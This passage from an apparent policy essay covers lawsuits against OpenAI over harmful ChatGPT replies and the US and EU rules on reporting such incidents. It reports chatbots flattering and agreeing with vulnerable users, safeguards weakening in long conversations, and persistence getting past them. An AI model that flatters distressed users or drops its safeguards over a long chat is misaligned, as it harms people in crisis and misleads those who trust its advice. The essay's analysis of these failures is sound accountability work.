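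The kind of knowledge that matters for liability depends on the cause of the harmful reply. With random error, a company can know how many harmful replies to expect without knowing who will receive them. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be a good answer to a claim that the company should have stopped one particular person, but it is weaker against a claim that the company accepted a known rate of dangerous replies when it could have lowered it.

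As evidence of drift, the Raine family's lawyers rely on OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, which they say the company "was forced to admit". OpenAI published the statement on 26 August 2025, the day the family sued and more than four months after Adam Raine's death. It proves what the company knew by then, but the family needs earlier test results or internal messages to prove what it knew in April.

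The argument about disposition has a similar problem with dates. Florida's complaint lists five people who used GPT-4o, including Raine and Brooks, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become overly supportive. The admission concerned an update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. Raine had died on 11 April, so he cannot have used that update. The admission may still be relevant to his case if earlier versions had the same tendency, as people briefed on GPT-4o's retirement have suggested. Brooks's conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had publicly described the problem, so the admission is better evidence in his case that OpenAI knew about it. But OpenAI can reply that it had already withdrawn the update.

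Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes. This shows that OpenAI knew about a general risk, but not that it knew how often the failure occurred or that it would affect people in distress. A harm rate for crisis conversations, measured before release, would be much stronger evidence.

### The states' suits of 2026

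Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and Texas sued later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the eight states are suing under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. The suits share legal counsel and large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the eight complaints should not count as eight independent investigations.

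Consumer-protection law largely concerns the difference between what a company tells customers and what it sells them. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Iowa's case against OpenAI relies on the state's Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona's challenges both the marketing and the design of ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks adequately. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT.

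Random error can help a plaintiff who alleges deception. Florida cites a study in which two users sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage to an AI model. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and told the other to seek emergency care. The difference may have come from sampling or from small differences in wording. Either way, a company that advertises such a system as reliable medical help is open to a deception claim, even if the system has no tendency towards bad advice.

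The states' main theory, however, is about disposition. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging and then abused the trust this created, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida goes further, calling sycophancy a feature designed to manipulate users into longer conversations. The published evidence does not establish that intention, since training can produce sycophancy by accident. But Florida may not need to prove it, because its statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

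Florida is vague about what a better design would be. It proposes a chatbot without the harmful features and says the company should listen more to its own safety staff. Comparing harm rates in two versions of the chatbot would be more persuasive, but OpenAI has most of that evidence until the parties exchange documents.

OpenAI answered the eight states by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It also told the Associated Press that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures describe typical users, and the average can stay low even if some teenagers use ChatGPT far more. The Raine family's lawyers say their son was sending hundreds of messages a day by April 2025.

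OpenAI added that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep building safeguards with experts. Nobody can reasonably demand a harm rate of zero, so this is a fair response to an accusation based on a few random errors. It does not address the claim that ChatGPT tends to agree with vulnerable people. OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT does this to answer that claim.

### What companies must report

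The reporting laws are mostly written for larger disasters than harmful chatbot conversations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving conduct such as expert help with a biological weapon. They also include a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by tampering with its weights.

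The death of one user after a harmful conversation will therefore rarely qualify. A lawyer might argue that it resulted from loss of control, which has no minimum number of victims, but that phrase does not describe an ordinary reply to an ordinary user well. Even a disposition that harmed a thousand users one at a time would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the harm would not come from a single incident. In a report, the developer must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but does not have to name a cause.

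New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A single harmful conversation is unlikely to trigger a report in either state.

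California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition depends partly on what a chatbot can do, it may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

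From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals their chatbots made. They do not have to report harmful replies. If OpenAI's count is right, Raine's conversations would have added more than 100 referrals to such a report, but the report would not have shown that anything else had gone wrong.

The European Union comes closest to requiring an explanation of an individual incident. Under its AI Act, serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to their health. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to national authorities, within 10 days for a death and usually within 15 days otherwise. Providers must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could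 affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would preserve the evidence needed for a replay. However, a general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". They must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks for a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident, the factors that contributed to them, and any related patterns or near misses. For these companies, one death linked to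 a conversation could require a report, not necessarily public, that distinguishes random error from drift and disposition, even if it doesn't use those terms.

| Law | Does it cover one harmful conversation? | Must the company state the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Rarely | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Unlikely | No full analysis |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unlikely | Unlikely to arise |
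| California SB 243 | Not individually; the annual report counts referrals | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if it leads to death or serious harm and the chatbot is high-risk | The provider must investigate |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Possibly, if it leads to death or serious harm | Yes, for companies that follow the code |

### What companies arguably owe

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), written by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists questions that policymakers could put to AI companies. Policymakers could ask whether a company has informed users who were exposed to dangerous sycophantic replies and, if not, why not. They could also ask whether it has checked if unsafe replies are more common with longer memory or chat histories, and how quickly it responds to a harmful pattern. These questions create no legal duty, but they suggest a different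 disclosure for each cause.

A company that blames random error should publish the error rate and the number of replies it is based on. For example, it could report four threats in 3 million replies to homework questions from a named version, which is about 1.3 per million, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 3.4. It should also explain how it found the threats, since searching all replies will find more of them than counting user complaints. Google published no such rate for the Gemini threat.

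If the company blames drift, readers need a curve of the harm rate by conversation length, for conversations of the same kind. If the rate stayed near 1 percent for the first 20 turns and reached 8 percent by turn 100, for example, the company could show a warning around turn 20 and offer a new chat that carries over any signs of risk from the old one.

Users would need to see that warning in the conversation, since few read technical reports. Someone deep in a delusion may ignore it, but relatives can act on a public warning. Megan Garcia alleges that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known about the dangers.

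If the cause is a disposition, the company should disclose what in the training produced it, which versions had it and when people used them. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update come close to this, though they lack a sycophancy rate. The company should also notify people who used the affected version, much as US carmakers must notify owners of a safety defect. A short message could have told users that ChatGPT was more likely than usual to agree with them between 24 and 29 April 2025, and suggested that they recheck any advice about medicines, money or relationships. It is hard to decide how strong a tendency must be to justify a notice, but some threshold is needed because people would learn to ignore notices if they received one for every small change.

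### Reasons for holding back

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing transcripts but not to publishing failure rates, since a table of failures by model version need not identify anyone. SB 243 already forbids personal identifiers in the annual reports it requires. In the Raine case, OpenAI cited privacy when it filed the chats under seal. According to a December 2025 update from OpenAI, the family then chose to keep only a selected portion sealed. The wishes of the user or their family should carry more weight here than the company's. Notifying only users who seemed delusional raises a different problem, because the company must first infer their mental state from their chats. Notifying everyone who used the model version avoids this.

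Companies also have reason to fear that what they disclose will be used against them. The Raine family quickly made OpenAI's statement about long conversations part of their argument. US federal evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that a product was defective, but this protection does not normally cover a company's explanation of what went wrong.

Companies that stay silent also face legal risk, since the states accuse OpenAI of hiding known dangers. Disclosure can provide a defence, because the court in *Garcia* noted that a plaintiff who already knew about a danger cannot blame the injury on a missing warning. Legislators could reduce the remaining disincentive to disclose. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and US law bars using National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection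 for root-cause reports on chatbots seems sensible, provided that plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying logs.

Detailed disclosures could also help people who want harmful output. Anyone who reads that a certain pretext or wording defeats a safeguard can use it until the company fixes the safeguard. A harm rate or a curve reveals far less, and researchers such as Salmani and Lewis have already published evidence that persistence works. Companies can give regulators the exact prompts in confidence and publish only the figures.

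The best reason for caution is that early explanations are often wrong, as they were for GPT-4o's sycophancy and Anthropic's serving faults. A deadline of 72 hours or even 15 days may push a company to name a cause before it has finished the replays and searched its logs, and it may then defend that explanation in court for years.

The EU's code handles this by separating the facts from the explanation. A company makes an initial report, sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A first public statement could do the same by giving the model version, the dates and the number of harmful replies in the first 200 replays, and listing the cause as unknown.
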